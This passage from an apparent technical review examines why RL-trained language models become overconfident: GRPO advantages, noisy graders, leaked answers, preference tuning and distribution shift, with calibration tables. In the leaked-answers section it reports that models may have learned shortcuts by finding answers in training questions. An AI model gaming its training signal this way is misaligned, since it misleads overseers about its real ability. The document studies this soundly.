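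*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained with GRPO memorized wrong answers they had produced during training, most of all on the hardest questions. A penalty for drifting from the original model lowered the memorization scores by only 0.52 points on average. The paper suggests that GRPO's advantages may be responsible. With a plain correctness reward, a wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65 if the other seven responses in its group are right, but only −0.38 if just one of them is. GRPO therefore discourages each wrong answer least on the questions where wrong answers are most common.

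Simulated events can help show whether overconfidence comes from memorization or a distorted reward. If the engineer draws a new outcome on every pass, there is nothing to memorize, so any overconfidence must have another cause. Bereket and Leskovec's simulation comes close to this. Their table had entries only for whole categories, so it couldn't store the outcomes of separate questions, yet the division still drove its reports to the extremes. In real data, memorization would produce extreme reports that match the recorded outcome even when it was unlikely, whereas the division pushes reports towards whichever outcome is more likely.

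### Noisy grading and leaked answers

A grader that makes mistakes changes the probability that the model learns to report. If it misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, an answer with a 90% chance of being right has an 86% chance of passing, so the model should report 86%. Random errors like these cause hedging. A lenient grader that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones causes slight overconfidence, because an answer with a 70% chance of being right has a 71.5% chance of passing. In general, the resulting error in average confidence can't exceed the share of answers that the grader misjudges.

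Chandak and colleagues graded answers with a small language model during training and a larger one during testing. The two agreed about 97% of the time, and manual checks found at least 95% of the grades correct. Grading errors at that rate can't explain a 30-point gap between confidence and accuracy. An engineer can measure the effect of grading errors by having people regrade a sample and recalculating the calibration error.

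Leaked answers may do more harm. Over 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues' pipeline selected contained the answer, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. *Curating the Future*, a later version of their paper, also reports that training directly on the generated questions lowered performance. The researchers suspect that the model learned shortcuts. If a model learns to find the answer in the question, high confidence would be justified during training but not afterwards. Retraining on cleaned questions with the same reward would show how much of the overconfidence comes from leaked answers rather than a distorted score.

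### Do accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions?

Ma and colleagues argue that training for accuracy conflicts with calibration when a model is overconfident. Training for accuracy makes right answers more likely. If right answers also tend to carry higher confidence, average confidence rises, while calibration requires it to fall.

Their proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, but training for accuracy raises it. Suppose an update moves one percentage point of probability from a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.80 to a right answer with a stated confidence of 0.95. Average confidence rises by 0.15 percentage points and accuracy by a full point, so the gap shrinks. This holds for any such move, because two stated confidences can't differ by more than 1. The goals of accuracy and calibration can still interfere in a neural network because they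 share parameters, but the proof doesn't establish that they must.

The experiment is better evidence. Ma and colleagues gave the answer and the stated confidence separate rewards, and trained each one only on its own reward. On the five mathematics benchmarks, the model's accuracy was 60.8% and its ECE was 0.128, compared with 57.3% and 0.258 without the separation. One possible reason is that a single combined reward makes the confidence updates noisier, because they also depend on the point for a correct answer, which carries no information about which confidence was best for that answer.

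Their confidence reward is improper. It is minus the absolute distance between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the answer's own correctness with the group's success rate. Suppose the mix is half and half, and the model is right 70% of the time but can't tell when. The target is then 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. The median target minimizes the average absolute error, so the model does best by always reporting 0.85 rather than 0.7. The model trained with this reward still had a slightly lower ECE than the 0.139 that Ma and colleagues obtained with Damani and colleagues' proper reward, so a low calibration error doesn't prove that the reward was proper.

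Forecasts of outside events cleanly test the conflict, because the model reports only a probability and gets no reward for correctness. The gene models had no such conflict, but the division still made them overconfident.

### Preference tuning

Developers often train models on human preferences between pairs of answers. If people prefer confident answers, right or wrong, this training rewards confidence directly. None of the matched runs described here tests that explanation for overconfidence.

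Preference tuning could still have contributed, because the starting models in those runs were already overconfident. Before doing any training of their own, Ma and colleagues tested models of several families and sizes on competition mathematics, and every ECE was above 0.3. Qwen3-8B had already been through its developer's post-training, so the result can't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of earlier training. Asking the same questions with the same prompt just before and just after preference tuning would separate them. Repeating the tuning on preference data in which confident and hesitant answers win equally often when they are equally accurate would show whether raters' preference for confident answers is responsible.

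### New kinds of question

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics with a correctness reward, then asked for their confidence on mathematics and on six other datasets of reasoning and factual questions:

| Model | ECE on mathematics, before | After | ECE on other tasks, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
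| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

On mathematics, accuracy rose and expected calibration error (ECE) fell. On the other tasks, ECE rose for every model. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on those tasks fell from 51.4% to 47.2%. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, and rose from about 85% to 95%. Lower accuracy therefore accounts for roughly four points of the 14-point increase in ECE, and higher confidence accounts for the other ten.

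Leaving out the division doesn't guarantee that calibration carries over either. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's method and tested it as an agent that searches for its own evidence. On one benchmark, its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 42.8%, but its Brier score, summed over the options, worsened from −0.731 to −0.765. On another, the Brier score improved from −0.612 to −0.583. The model had learned from articles that its trainers supplied, and it searched less than the untrained model did. Chandak and colleagues' own model, however, also became better calibrated on three general question sets unrelated to forecasting.

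A shift in the questions makes a model overconfident only on questions unlike those it was trained on. A distorted reward also makes it overconfident on fresh questions of the same kind as the training questions, so testing the model on those separates the two causes.

Two causes can also cancel out. Lee and Lee's own method asks the model for a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. For a right answer, it penalizes the squared gap between the two confidences; for a wrong one, it penalizes the square of the second. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and the model has a belief p, the expected reward is highest when the second number is p times the first, and the best stated confidence in the answer is

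q = p/(1 + p(1 − p))

For a belief of 0.7, that is 0.58. The method lowered ECE on the other tasks to 0.16–0.19, compared with 0.20–0.28 for the same models trained with Damani and colleagues' reward. Some of that gain may come from a reward for understatement that offsets overconfidence on unfamiliar questions.

### What can an outsider infer about a deployed model?

A published calibration error or hallucination rate isn't enough to show that a reward was distorted. Damani and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.37 after training on correctness alone, and Bereket and Leskovec's Qwen3-4B had an ECE of 0.292 after training on a log score divided by its spread. The errors are similar, although only the second model was trained on a distorted score for confidence.

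An outsider would need to know several details of a deployed model's training to attribute its overconfidence to one of these transforms: whether training rewarded stated confidence, which score it used, where any clipping took place and what the scores were divided by. They would also have to rule out the effects of preference tuning and repeated data. If the developer doesn't disclose these training details, the model's calibration, whether good or bad, doesn't show whether the reward was proper.

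Asking a released model about coins and dice won't show how much of its overconfidence these transforms explain. The model can work out those odds from textbook rules and report them correctly, even if its training rewarded exaggeration on questions that require judgment. Events with known probabilities are useful mainly to someone who can train a model on them.

### How large are the measured effects?

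| Change to training | Models and tasks | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing scores by the group's spread | Table of numbers, simulated events | ECE higher by 0.24 |
| | Qwen3-4B, gene experiments | ECE higher by 0.26 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 14B, Polymarket questions | Forecasts in the outer tenths up from 7.9% to 39.3% |
| | GLM-4.5-Air (106B), events with two or more outcomes | Brier score lower by 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from −2 to 0, excluding the effect of unusable answers |
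| Leaving the Brier score out of a correctness reward | Four models of 7B to 8B, mathematics and HotpotQA | ECE higher by 0.06 to 0.34 on the training task and by 0.12 to 0.30 on others |
| Updating answer and confidence with one combined reward | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | ECE higher by 0.13 |

The largest model in these comparisons has 106 billion parameters, and all the tasks have short answers or a fixed set of outcomes. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of a floor under the score, a squashing function or best-of-n selection, so for now we can only calculate how large those effects are in language models.
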